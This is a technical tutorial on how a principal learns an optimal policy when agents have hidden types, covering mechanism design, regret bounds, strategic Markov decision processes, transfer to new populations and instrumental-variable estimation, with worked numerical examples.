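# Learning a principal's optimal policy when agents have hidden types: regret and sample bounds

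## The principal-agent problem and what it means to learn in it

The principal-agent problem in economics concerns delegation between parties who know different things. A principal sets the rules, and an agent responds to them in his own interest. Examples include employers and employees, insurers and drivers, and shareholders and chief executives. The agent has private information, his type θ, which determines his preferences and may also affect what the principal earns. He may also take actions that she cannot observe.

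For example, a tutor chooses exercises for a pupil who finds either algebra or geometry easy. Only the pupil knows which, and this is his type. His hidden action is how hard he works on the exercises at home. If the tutor asks which subject troubles him, he may name the easy one to get light homework. He may also skimp on whatever she sets. Economists call the problem of getting honest reports adverse selection, and that of getting unseen effort moral hazard. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) treats both as limits on what an institution can achieve, on a par with limited resources.

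Most classical theory is about which rules are best for a principal who already knows how common each type is and what each type wants. In the learning problem, she does not know these things and has to find good rules by trying them out, round after round, on agents who respond to each one.

### Myerson's model, step by step

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, combined hidden types and hidden actions in one model. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, adapt that model to repeated play. One round of their version works as follows.

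1. Chance draws the agent's type θ from a distribution f. He learns θ and the principal does not.
2. The principal announces a mechanism π. For each type θ that the agent might report, it gives the probability π(θ, x) that she will take action x.
3. The agent reports a type θ′, which may or may not be his own.
4. The principal draws her action x from the probabilities π(θ′, ·), as announced.
5. The agent sees x and chooses an action a, which she does not see.
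6. The two actions and the type produce a random outcome o. The principal receives a reward U(θ, x, a, o) and the agent receives V(θ, x, a, o).

We can picture a mechanism as a table with one row for each type. Each row is a lottery over the principal's actions, and the agent picks a row by reporting a type. One row of the tutor's table might be "geometry with probability 0.7, algebra with probability 0.3". The principal commits to the table before she hears the report, so she cannot later use the report against the agent in a way he did not foresee.

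Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, present a version of Myerson's mechanisms in which the principal also recommends an action that the agent is free to ignore. They show that the model includes contracts (payments that depend on the outcome), Stackelberg games (where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds) and information design (where the principal chooses what to reveal). They also remark that most research since 1982 has addressed hidden types or hidden actions but not both.

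### The principal's problem and the revelation principle

The principal finds her best mechanism by reasoning backwards from the agent's last choice. After seeing x, an agent of type θ takes the action a that maximizes his expected reward. V(θ, x) denotes his resulting expected reward, and U(θ, x) denotes the principal's. The hidden action does not appear in U(θ, x) because the function already accounts for the action a type-θ agent will choose after seeing x.

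One step earlier he chooses his report. He compares the rows of the table and reports the type r(θ) whose row is worth most to him, that is, the r that maximises

Σₓ π(r, x) V(θ, x).

The principal, looking ahead to these reports, chooses π to maximise

Σ_θ f(θ) Σₓ π(r(θ), x) U(θ, x).

This is a two-level problem, since the quantity the principal maximises contains the solution of another maximisation for every agent type. It is awkward to solve directly because a small change in π can move a type from one row to another, and her reward may then jump. When two rows are worth exactly the same to the agent, the usual convention is that he chooses the one the principal prefers. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not rely on the agent's goodwill, because she can adjust the table slightly to make that row strictly better for him.

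The revelation principle removes the inner maximisation, because it shows that the principal loses nothing by considering only mechanisms under which every type does best by telling the truth. Suppose that under some mechanism a pupil of type 1 gains most by claiming to be type 2. The tutor can write a new table in which the row for type 1 is a copy of the old row for type 2, and every other type likewise gets the row it would have chosen. Honest pupils now receive what their best reports used to bring them. A lie can't do better, because every row in the new table comes from the old one, and each type had already picked its favourite there. Everyone, including the tutor, ends up with the same lottery as before. Myerson describes the new plan as simulating the lying on each person's behalf, after which "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

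Mechanisms that pass this test are incentive compatible, and the inequalities that define them are the incentive constraints. With truth-telling built in, r(θ) is simply θ, and the principal's problem becomes a linear programme:

maximise Σ_θ f(θ) Σₓ π(θ, x) U(θ, x)

subject to Σₓ π(θ, x) V(θ, x) ≥ Σₓ π(θ′, x) V(θ, x) for every pair of different types θ and θ′,

where each row of π consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The left side of the inequality is what type θ gets by honesty, and the right side is what he gets by posing as θ′. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the entries of the table, so standard software solves the programme quickly. With ten types and five actions there are 50 unknown probabilities and 90 incentive constraints.

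Because actions are hidden, Gan and colleagues write the constraint in the version with recommendations so that an agent who lies about his type may also disobey the recommendation that follows. Setting θ′ equal to θ in the same inequality covers an agent who reports honestly and then disobeys, so a single family of inequalities ensures both honesty and obedience.

A principal who learns from data will want honesty to be strictly better than lying, so that a small mistake of hers does not make lying the better choice. In their proof of the revelation principle, Wu and colleagues mix a little of the uniform lottery into each row, then tilt the row slightly towards what its own type prefers. This makes truth-telling strictly optimal, and the principal's loss shrinks to zero as the tilt does. The proof requires different types to have different preferences, because no table could separate two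 types who rank all lotteries the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose the tutor can give the pupil either an algebra sheet (A) or a geometry sheet (B). The pupil is equally likely to be either of two types. Type 1 finds algebra easy and gains 1 from A and nothing from B. Type 2 finds geometry easy and gains 1 from B and nothing from A. The tutor gains 1 only when the pupil gets the sheet he dislikes, because he learns from that one. Effort plays no part in this example.

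If she could see types, she would give B to type 1 and A to type 2, and earn 1 every time. If she announces the same rule without seeing types, a type 1 pupil says he is type 2 and receives A, a type 2 pupil says he is type 1 and receives B, and she earns 0.

Now take the incentive constraints into account. Let p be the probability of A after a report of type 1, and q the probability of A after a report of type 2. Type 1 wants A as often as possible, so he is honest if p ≥ q. Type 2 wants B as often as possible, so he is honest if 1 − q ≥ 1 − p, which is again p ≥ q. The tutor's expected reward is

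½(1 − p) + ½q = ½ − ½(p − q).

Because p cannot be smaller than q, she can earn at most 1/2, and she earns it exactly when p = q. Her best policy therefore ignores the report. For example, she can toss a coin or always set algebra. If she wants honesty to be strictly better than lying, she can set p a little above q, and a gap of 0.02 reduces her earnings by 0.01.

The principal loses half of her reward because she cannot see types, and no better way of asking about them would recover it. This example is extreme because the two parties want opposite things. Where their interests partly agree, reports are useful, but the constraints still cause some loss. Myerson works through a sale in which an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A natural rule is to trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at the price halfway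 between their values. This rule fails because a seller with value $0 expects a profit of $30 if he is honest and $45 if he claims that his value is $80. Among rules that remove the incentive to lie, treat both sides alike and force nobody to trade at a loss, the one with the most trade lets a sale go ahead only five times in six when exactly one side is eager to deal (the seller at $0 or the buyer at $100). The eager side makes a profit of just $20 when such a sale goes ahead. A seller with value $0 then expects $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, but a sale that would have benefited both sides falls through one time in twelve.

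### What the principal can see

The principal can write down this linear programme only if she knows the distribution f, her own rewards U and the agent's rewards V. In the learning problem she lacks some or all of this information, and how fast she can learn depends on what she observes in each round.

The principal may see agents' reports of their types, if her mechanism asks for them. Even a false report is informative, since it tells her which option the agent liked best. She may see the agent's actions, as a shopkeeper sees what a customer buys. Often she sees only an outcome, such as a sales figure, and has to guess the effort behind it. In most models she also sees her own reward, though usually with noise and without knowing which type of agent produced it.

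In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the principal sees the report, the outcome and her own reward. She never sees the agent's true type, his action or his reward, and she knows neither reward function at the start. Hu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry*, also hide both the type and the action, but their agents make no report. The principal sees her reward and a signal that depends on the agent's type and action. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, assume that at the end of every step both sides learn everything that happened in it, including what the other knew. They do so because without this assumption the general problem is computationally intractable, even for a principal who knows all the probabilities.

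Wu and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning general contracts, where the principal receives no reports, have losses that grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, and that there is a matching lower bound. They attribute the much slower growth of losses under their own method to the extra information in the reports.

The principal cannot learn everything about the agent, but she does not need to. Doubling all of a type's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the incentive constraints, so she only has to learn how each type weighs her actions against one another. She also does not need to learn f and U separately. Her expected reward is the sum of π(θ, x)f(θ)U(θ, x) over the table's entries, so it is enough to learn the products f(θ)U(θ, x). In the tutor's example, these products are 1/2 for the two disliked sheets and 0 for the two easy ones.

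### Regret and sample complexity

Two measures say how well a learning principal does. Regret adds up what she loses while learning. If u* is the expected reward per round from the best mechanism, then after T rounds

Regret(T) = T·u* − (the sum of her expected rewards in rounds 1 to T).

In the tutor's example u* is 1/2. If she spends 100 rounds on the naive rule that earns 0 and then switches to tossing a coin, her regret is 50 and stays there. She learns only if her regret grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per round goes to zero. Results usually come in Õ notation, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so Õ(√T) covers both 3√T and √T·(log T)³.

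The benchmark matters as much as the rate. A tutor who sees types earns 1 per round, and against that benchmark even the optimal mechanism would have a regret of T/2. The standard benchmark is therefore the value of the linear programme, which assumes that the agent reports honestly when that is in its interest and considers only the current round. When agents also consider later rounds, the literature calls the measure strategic regret.

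Sample complexity is the number of rounds the principal needs before she can name a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. It does not count the losses she incurs during those rounds.

A bound on regret implies a bound on sample complexity. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, give the argument. Suppose that regret after T rounds is at most C√T. The average loss per round is then at most C/√T. Pick one of the T policies at random. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed three times its average, its loss is at most 3C/√T with probability at least 2/3. Setting 3C/√T equal to ε and solving for T gives

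T = 9C²/ε².

If regret grows like C·T^(2/3) instead, the average loss is C/T^(1/3), and the same steps give

T = 27C³/ε³.

So the number of rounds grows as 1/ε² when regret is of order √T, and as 1/ε³ when it is of order T^(2/3). With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means 900 and 27,000 rounds. At ε = 0.01, it means 90,000 and 27 million. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues prove the T^(2/3) rate for a principal and an agent who interact over many steps, and it matches a lower bound that others had proved for a related problem. The argument works only if every round's loss is zero or more, which is true when u* is the most the principal could earn in a round. An agent who is planning for later rounds may sometimes give her more than that.

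The way back is less favourable. Say that the principal needs 1/ε² rounds to find a policy within ε of the best. She can spend those rounds exploring, at a loss of up to 1 each, and then use what she found for the rest of the time, at a loss of ε each. Her total loss is about 1/ε² + εT. The choice ε = T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and gives 2T^(2/3), which is 20,000 over a million rounds, where √T would be 1,000. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) shows that this gap is unavoidable in general for regret bounds that start from a sample bound at one fixed accuracy. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name in learning theory for guarantees of this sort.)

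That paper uses PAC in a stricter sense than Jin and colleagues do. It counts every round, however late, in which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal, and requires the total to be finite. A regret bound cannot guarantee this, because a learner with √T regret may keep making rare large mistakes forever. The paper solves this with a guarantee that covers all values of ε at once. If, for every ε, the loss exceeds ε in at most C/ε² rounds, then adding up the losses over all values of ε gives a regret of at most 2√(CT). The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this conversion to derive regret bounds from all such uniform guarantees.

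In the principal-agent problem, a sample bound of 1/ε² is a weaker result than a regret bound of √T. Hu and colleagues prove the sample bound for agents with hidden types and hidden actions. Wu and colleagues prove the regret bound, up to logarithmic factors, in their own setting.

### Markov decision processes

So far each round has been separate, but often one round affects the next. For example, what the tutor sets this week affects what the pupil can do next week. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number of steps H. The H steps make up an episode. At step h the decision-maker sees the state s, takes an action x and receives a reward R(s, x). The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and x. A policy gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for every state and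 step.

The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average from a given state to the end of the episode. The best achievable value V*, a quantity separate from the agent's reward V, satisfies a simple recursion. At step h,

V*(s, h) = the maximum over x of [ R(s, x) + the average of V*(s′, h + 1) over next states s′ ],

with V* equal to zero after step H. Someone who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can work backwards from the last step and read off the best policy. A learner who does not know them plays T episodes, and her regret is the sum, over episodes, of the best value minus the value of the policy she used.

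Jin and colleagues analysed a form of Q-learning for an MDP with no agent in it. The method keeps one running estimate of future reward for each state, action and step. With S states and A actions, its regret over T episodes is Õ(√(H⁴SAT)) for large enough T, which is within a factor of √H of the lower bound for any method. This implies that about H⁴SA/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. These bounds are a baseline for the harder case in which an agent with a hidden type influences the rewards and transitions.

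### Exploration, optimism and pessimism

In each round, the principal can exploit, by using the policy that looks best so far, or explore, by trying one she knows less about. A tutor who only exploits may settle on a poor rule because a better one did badly the first time she tried it, while a tutor who only explores never benefits from what she has learned.

A common compromise is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then, but this can fail badly. Jin and colleagues recall an MDP known as the combination lock, which gives a reward only if the learner takes one particular action at each of the first H/2 steps. Until it does, the learner's estimates do not change. Random choices hit the right sequence with probability at most A^(−H/2). With two actions and 40 steps, that is less than one episode in a million.

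Optimism works much better. For every action, the learner computes the range of values that are plausible given her data, and acts as if the highest were correct. In Jin and colleagues' algorithm, all estimates begin at H, the highest possible value, and each update adds a bonus that shrinks like 1/√t after t visits to the same state and action. An option she has rarely tried keeps a large bonus, so she eventually tries it. She then either finds that it is good or lowers her estimate of it.

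Optimism also explains the square root. As long as the principal's estimate lies above the true optimum, her loss in an episode cannot exceed the amount by which she overestimates the policy she chose. That amount falls like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t from t = 1 to T is at most 2√T. If the principal knows the incentive constraints and the agent ignores the future, learning the best mechanism is a linear bandit problem, because her reward is linear in the entries of the table. Optimism then gives a regret of Õ(√T) again.

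When the constraints themselves are estimates, a small error can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. Suppose she estimates that the row she intends for some type is worth 0.50 to him and the row she intends for another type is worth 0.49, so she expects him to be honest. If the second row is really worth 0.51 to him, he will take it instead. If she earns 1 when he picks the first row and 0 when he picks the second, an error of 0.02 reduces her payoff by 1. An optimistic learner would make such errors regularly, since she would treat a mechanism as incentive compatible whenever the data left that even barely possible.

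The cautious alternative is pessimism, which means acting on the least favourable values consistent with the data. A pessimistic principal uses a mechanism only if it satisfies the incentive constraints for every reward function V that is still plausible. Wu and colleagues combine pessimism with optimism. Their algorithm first narrows the choice to mechanisms that are safe in this pessimistic sense, with a small margin, and then picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the principal's own reward. The principal loses little reward by being cautious as long as she can estimate the agent's preferences quickly, because the set of safe mechanisms then soon approaches the full set of incentive-compatible ones.

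## Agents with hidden types inside a Markov decision process

In an ordinary MDP, only the principal acts. Yu, Yang and Fan (2022) add agents to this model in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, and call the result a strategic MDP. At each step the principal acts, then a new agent with a hidden type responds in his own interest. His response affects both the principal's reward and the next state.

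The model combines two earlier lines of work. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a leader who faces myopic followers over many steps, but the followers have no private information. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) studies agents with hidden types who respond to the principal in a single step.

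Yu and colleagues study a principal who works from a fixed set of past records. They left the online case, in which she gathers data through her own choices, to later work. Hu and colleagues then studied that case, calling it an online strategic interaction model. The interaction within a step is essentially the same in both models.

### One step of the model

Each episode has H steps. In the notation of the previous section, a step runs as follows.

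1. The principal sees the state s and takes an action x.
2. An agent arrives. Chance draws his type θ from a distribution f, and only he learns it.
3. He takes the action a that maximises his own reward in this step, V(s, x, θ, a). The principal does not see a.
4. The principal sees a signal o, which chance draws from the probabilities F(o | s, x, θ).
5. She receives the reward r = R(s, x, o) + φ(θ) + noise.
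6. The next state is s′ = G(s, x, o) + ψ(θ) + noise.

All these functions may differ from step to step, although the notation leaves out the step number. F already accounts for the agent's choice of a, as U(θ, x) did in the previous section.

The principal looks for the best action in each state and treats the agents' responses as part of her environment. The agents make no reports here, and she offers them no table of lotteries to choose from, so the incentive constraints of Myerson's model don't apply.

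The agent's hidden type affects the principal's reward both by changing the signal o and by adding an amount φ(θ) that she cannot separate from noise. Because the type influences both o and r, an ordinary regression of rewards on signals gives a biased estimate of R.

Yu and colleagues assume that the type at each step is independent of the types at other steps and of all earlier states and actions. This is natural when a different person arrives each time and past choices don't affect who comes. They also suggest a reading with only one agent, a job candidate whose successive interviews test different qualities, such as leadership and technical skill. That reading requires the qualities to be unrelated. If good leaders also tend to be good engineers, the hiring manager can learn something about the second quality from the first interview, and the independence assumption fails.

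### Shareholders and a chief executive

Hu and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a company's shareholders as the principal and its chief executive as the agent. Suppose each step is a year. The state s is the company's condition at the start of the year, such as its cash and market share. The shareholders choose a pay plan x, either a flat salary or a salary with share options. The executive's type θ is his ability, which he knows better than they do. After seeing the plan, he decides how hard to work, which is his hidden action. At the end of the year, the shareholders read the accounts, which are the signal o, and receive the return r. The company then starts the next year in a new condition s′.

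In this example with invented numbers, the accounts show either good or poor results, and executives are either able or mediocre. An able executive works harder when given options, which raises his probability of good results from 0.5 on a flat salary to 0.9. A mediocre executive has good results with probability 0.3 under either plan, because extra effort would not improve his results and he makes none. Good results are worth 10 to the shareholders and poor results are worth nothing. The options cost the shareholders 2 whatever the results.

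These probabilities are F, and the values 10, 0 and 2 define R. An able executive might also attract good staff, which benefits the shareholders by 1 whatever the accounts show, while a mediocre one drives staff away, which costs the shareholders 4. φ is therefore 1 for an able executive and −4 for a mediocre one. If four executives in five are able, φ averages zero, which satisfies Yu and colleagues' assumption about the unexplained part of the reward.

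### What manipulation means here

Yu and colleagues call the signal a manipulated feature, meaning that the agent's hidden choice changes the signal in the current step and that he makes this choice to increase his own reward in that step. Despite the word "manipulated", the choice need not involve deceit.

The change can come from honest work. In the main example of Harris and colleagues, a university announces how it will weigh an applicant's grades and test scores to predict how well he will do there. The applicant's type consists of the scores he would get without studying, the rate at which study raises them, and other circumstances that affect his later results. With one score and one kind of study, suppose the university gives the score a weight x, and a units of study raise the score by e·a but the effort lowers the applicant's payoff by a²/2. He maximises x·e·a − a²/2, so he chooses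 a = e·x and raises his score by e²x. At a weight of 2, an applicant with e = 3 gains 18 points and one with e = 1 gains 2. The university sees the final scores but cannot tell how much of each is due to study.

The extra points do not necessarily help the applicant at university. Harris and colleagues call a feature causally relevant if changing it changes the outcome. Studying mathematics may raise both the mathematics grade and later performance, whereas practising test technique may raise only the test score. The model can represent this difference if the signal has a separate entry for each feature, because R can then give weight to the mathematics grade and none to the test score.

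R gives real and cosmetic improvements the same value when they produce the same signal, because it depends on the signal and not on how the agent produced it. For example, a chief executive may report a higher profit because he sold more or because he cut research. If the accounts show only profit, R assigns both the same value, and the only available correction is the fixed amount φ(θ).

In other cases the agent does not distort the signal. Yu and colleagues give the example of a shop that recommends one product to a customer who buys another. The shop sees the purchase, so the signal is the customer's action. They contrast this with a clinical trial, where a patient who ignores the prescribed treatment may also misreport what he took.

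In all these examples the agent has no stake in later steps, so he ignores what the principal will infer from the signal and how she will treat the next agent. The same state, action and type therefore produce signals with the same probabilities in every episode, however the principal learns. This may not hold for the forward-looking agent of Wu and colleagues, who may give up reward today to steer the principal towards policies that suit him later.

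The chief executive fits this assumption badly because he usually stays for several years and knows that this year's results will affect next year's targets. The model suits one-off encounters better, such as between a university and its applicants.

### Averaging over types

The principal chooses x without knowing θ, so for planning she needs only the average consequences of each action. Yu and colleagues define an average reward and average transition probabilities:

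R̄(s, x) = Σ_θ f(θ) Σₒ F(o | s, x, θ) [ R(s, x, o) + φ(θ) ]

P̄(s′ | s, x) = Σ_θ f(θ) Σₒ F(o | s, x, θ) P(s′ | s, x, o, θ)

Here P(s′ | s, x, o, θ) is the probability of the next state according to the sixth line of the model. Both formulas go through every type and every signal that type might produce, and weight each consequence by its probability. (With continuous types or signals, integrals replace the sums.)

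The result, known as the aggregated model, is an ordinary MDP without types, hidden actions or signals. If the principal knows R̄ and P̄, she can find her best policy by backward induction, and she needs to consider only policies that depend on the current state. This requires types to be independent from one period to the next. If one executive served throughout with a fixed ability, the shareholders could learn about him from his past results, and they would do better to use that record than to average each year over all the executives they might have had.

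When 80% of executives are able, the chance of good results with options is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the shareholders' average reward is 7.8 − 2 = 5.8. On a flat salary the chance is 0.46 and the average reward is 4.6, so options are better by 1.2 a year. Good results may also improve the company's condition in later years, and the backward calculation adds this benefit to the immediate reward of 10.

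Hu and colleagues point out that if the population of agents never changes, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single decision-maker. The agents the principal meets are drawn from f, so each step gives her a sample from R̄ and P̄. She can record states, actions and rewards, ignore the signals, and run a standard method without modeling what the agents want. If there are finitely many states and actions, she can use the Q-learning algorithm from the previous section, with the same regret bound. The agents' hidden types make her rewards noisier, but she can estimate the averages without bias as long as her actions do not depend on those types.

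### A policy for a different population

The hidden structure matters when the principal learns from one population and wants a policy for another. Hu and colleagues consider cases where experiments in the target population are difficult and data from elsewhere are easier to get. Yu and colleagues mention a school that has exam data from one group of students and wants the best announcement about exam content for literature students.

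Suppose that the shareholders have learned from companies where 80% of executives are able, and now invest in a region where only 20% are. The average rewards, leaving φ aside for the moment, are:

| Population | With options | Flat salary | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 80% able | 5.8 | 4.6 | Options |
| Target, 20% able | 2.2 | 3.4 | Flat salary |

In this example, options are worth their cost only if more than half of the executives are able. A standard learner in the source population would learn the averages 5.8 and 4.6, but it could not work out from them what happens when the mix changes. To work out the second row, the shareholders need to know how much each result is worth to them (R) and how often each result will occur in the target population.

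The planning horizon can change the answer again. If a good result also leaves the company in a condition worth 20 more over the remaining years, it is worth 30 in all. Options raise the chance of a good result in the target population from 0.34 to 0.42, so their expected benefit is 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, which exceeds their cost. The shareholders therefore have to learn G as well as R before planning for the new region.

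The method transfers R and G, so both must be the same in the two populations. The distribution of types, the agents' preferences and the signal rule F may all differ, and Hu and colleagues do not require the principal to know F for the source population. They also show that a shift in the mean of the reward noise does not change which policy is best, because the shift is the same for every state and action. In the target population φ averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3, which reduces the reward from both plans by 3 and leaves the flat salary still 1.2 ahead. A shift in ψ can change the best policy, because it alters the next state and can lead the company into conditions where a different action is best.

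Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed the general theory of such transfers in *External Validity*. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and ask what the effect would be in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is the average of the Los Angeles effects weighted by New York's age distribution. The aggregated model reweights in much the same way, but the principal records no agent's type in either population, whereas the Los Angeles researchers recorded each patient's age.

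### What the principal must know in advance

Yu and colleagues assume that the principal plans knowing the target population's type distribution f, the agents' reward functions V, the signal rule F and the functions φ and ψ. Hu and colleagues likewise require her to know the target distribution of types and the rule that turns types into signals. These are strong assumptions for a model in which she cannot observe the agents' types.

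Yu and colleagues defend taking these quantities as given. They argue that the quantities affect the best policy but never appear in the data, so a learner can at most find the policy that suits the values it is given. They are right that the data can't supply these values. Records from companies with able executives, for example, don't show how many able executives there are elsewhere. But they don't address whether a principal could obtain this information from another source.

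Hu and colleagues also defend the assumption as standard, and in classical mechanism design it is, though some later work relaxes it. As *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (2019) recounts, Myerson's auction, which maximizes expected revenue, takes the distributions of the bidders' values as given. Economists have long had doubts about this. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, wrote that the field "assumes too much common knowledge" and set out to relax the assumption. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, replaced the known distributions with samples from unknown ones, and proved that under standard conditions a number of samples polynomial in the number of bidders and in 1/ε is both sufficient and necessary.

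The auction remedy does not carry over directly, because a seller in that model sees samples of the bidders' actual values, while a principal in a strategic MDP sees only signals. Inferring the types from something visible is risky, as Pearl and Bareinboim show. In a variant of their example, the researchers record language skills instead of age. New Yorkers might have better language skills because they are older, in which case the Los Angeles results need reweighting, or because they learn languages younger, in which case the results apply unchanged. The data on skills, treatment and outcomes are compatible with both explanations.

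The principal needs less than the full list, at least for rewards. Apart from the constant that φ contributes, R̄ depends on the distribution f and the rule F only through the overall frequency of each signal in a given state after a given action. The shareholders need to know only that good results occur 42% of the time with options and 34% without, not that 20% of the region's executives are able. If the type has no direct effect on the next state, the same frequencies also determine the transitions.

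The shareholders could estimate such frequencies from accounts in the target region, without seeing the returns. This would be useful where signals arrive well before rewards, as exam scores arrive before career outcomes. But the records must cover the actions under consideration. If companies in the region have always paid flat salaries, the shareholders can estimate the 34% from the accounts but not the 42%, which depends on how executives there respond to options. They could find that out by experiment, but if they can experiment in the target region and also see the returns there, they can use ordinary reinforcement learning and don't need to transfer anything.

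Mistakes in the assumed distribution also persist, even with more data from the source. Suppose the shareholders believe 55% of the target's executives are able when only 45% are. They choose options and lose 0.2 a year for as long as they hold that belief.

Errors can compound over many steps. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the principal assigns to any event involving the type and signal in one step. An error at step h changes the expected reward of that step by at most δ and the expected total from the remaining steps by at most δ(H − h). Summed over all H steps, the error in the value of any policy is at most δH(H + 1)/2. The principal may overestimate the value of the policy she chooses and underestimate the value of the best one, each by this amount, so her loss can reach δH(H + 1). With ten steps and an error of one percentage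 point, the loss is 1.1 out of a possible 10. The sample bound of Hu and colleagues assumes that the target distribution is exact, so any such loss adds to ε.

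## Why hidden types bias the data, and how the principal's own actions correct it

To plan for a new population, the principal needs the reward function R itself. Her records contain a state s, an action x, a signal o and a reward r for every step. Fitting r to s, x and o by least squares gives a biased estimate of R because the type θ is a confounder, a variable that affects both a predictor (here the signal) and the outcome (the reward). Suppose good accounts tend to come from able executives, who also bring benefits that the accounts don't show. The estimated effect of good accounts on the reward then includes those benefits.

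### A numerical example

Leave out the state, and let the principal choose x = 0 or x = 1 with equal odds. The type θ is +1 or −1 with equal odds, independently of x. The signal is o = x + θ and the reward is r = o + θ, so a signal higher by 1 raises the reward by exactly 1 when the type stays the same. There are four equally likely cases:

| Action x | Type θ (unseen) | Signal o | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
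| 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |

The least-squares slope of r on o is Cov(o, r)/Var(o). Since x has variance 1/4 and θ has variance 1, Var(o) is 1.25. The reward equals x + 2θ, so Cov(o, r) is 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, and the slope is 1.8. More data only brings the estimate closer to 1.8.

Adding the action to the regression makes the error larger. In all four rows r = 2o − x, so the regression fits perfectly and gives the signal a coefficient of 2. For a fixed action, all the variation in the signal comes from the type, so the signal's coefficient includes the type's whole effect.

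The principal can recover the true effect by comparing averages across her own actions. The signal and the reward both average 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, so switching the action raises each by 1. Dividing the change in reward by the change in signal gives the true effect, 1. The types cancel out because they are equally common under both actions. In general, the estimate is Cov(r, x)/Cov(o, x), which here is 0.25/0.25 = 1.

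The bias can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose x = 1 raises the average signal in the target population by 0.5 and costs the principal a known 0.7. She should choose x = 0, because the true gain from x = 1 is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. With the biased slope of 1.8, she expects a gain of 1.8 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.2 and makes the wrong choice at every step.

### When the action is a valid instrument

Statisticians call a variable like x an instrumental variable. Harris and colleagues noticed that a principal creates one when she announces a rule, and they give three conditions for the rule to be a valid instrument. The rule must change what she observes about the agent, affect the outcome only through those observations, and be independent of the agent's type.

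The method depends on the agent's strategic response. If no applicant studied in response to the university's rule, the rule would not change any scores, and comparing rules would not show how scores affect later results.

The principal's choice of x is not independent of the agents' types if she has private hints about the agents. Suppose she chooses x = 1 for three quarters of the +1 types and one quarter of the −1 types. Then Cov(r, x) is 0.75 and Cov(o, x) is 0.5, so the instrumental estimate is 1.5 instead of 1.

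The principal's action may also affect the reward by a route she does not observe. Harris and colleagues contrast their model with one by Shavit and colleagues, in which agents can change hidden attributes that affect the outcome. For example, a car insurance pricing rule may change unrecorded driving habits as well as recorded ones, in which case the rule is not a valid instrument. The same problem could arise in the company example of Hu and colleagues, where the executive affects staff morale, which the accounts do not show. The action is a valid instrument if morale depends only on his character, but the second condition fails if the pay plan changes how hard he works and this also affects morale.

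Harris and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated admissions data in which the SAT, a standardised test, had no effect on college grades. Ordinary least squares wrongly found an effect, but two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable method for linear models, did not, and its error shrank like 1/√T. The university can apply two-stage least squares to past records if its rule has varied, or it can vary the rule slightly on purpose.

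Yu and colleagues extend the idea to strategic MDPs, where the state and the action together are the instrument. The state qualifies because, by assumption, it is independent of the agent's type. The reward minus R(s, x, o) is φ(θ) plus noise, and if φ averages zero then

E[ r − R(s, x, o) | s, x ] = 0.

This is the conditional moment equation, which says that the part of the reward R leaves unexplained averages zero for each state and action. The equation fails if we also condition on the signal. In the table, a signal of 2 occurs only with type +1, and the unexplained part is then always 1.

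### The minimax estimator

For a candidate R, let m(s, x) be the average unexplained reward at a given state and action. The true R makes m zero everywhere, so the principal would like to minimise the average of m². With only two actions and no state, she can estimate m by averaging the records for each action. With a large or continuous set of states, she may see each state-action pair only once, and then she has a single value of r − R in place of the average m. Squaring that single value gives

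E[(r − R)²] = E[m²] + E[the variance of r − R given s and x].

The left side is the ordinary least-squares criterion. In the example, for a line with slope c and the best constant, the two terms on the right are (1 − c)²/4 and (2 − c)². The first is smallest at the true slope of 1. The second, the variance term, is smallest at 2 and biases the estimate to 1.8, where the sum is smallest.

The solution is to rewrite the square. For any number m, the largest value of mf − ½f² over all f is ½m², reached at f = m. This is a simple case of Fenchel duality. Applying it at every state and action gives

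½E[m(s, x)²] = max over f of { E[(r − R(s, x, o)) f(s, x)] − ½E[f(s, x)²] }.

Here r − R can replace its average m because f depends only on s and x, and so is constant within each state-action pair. Nothing inside the braces squares an average, so for any given f the principal can estimate both terms from single observations. Her estimate of R is the candidate that minimises

max over f in 𝓕 of (1/T) Σ [ (r − R(s, x, o)) f(s, x) − ½f(s, x)² ],

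where the sum is over the T recorded episodes at a given step.

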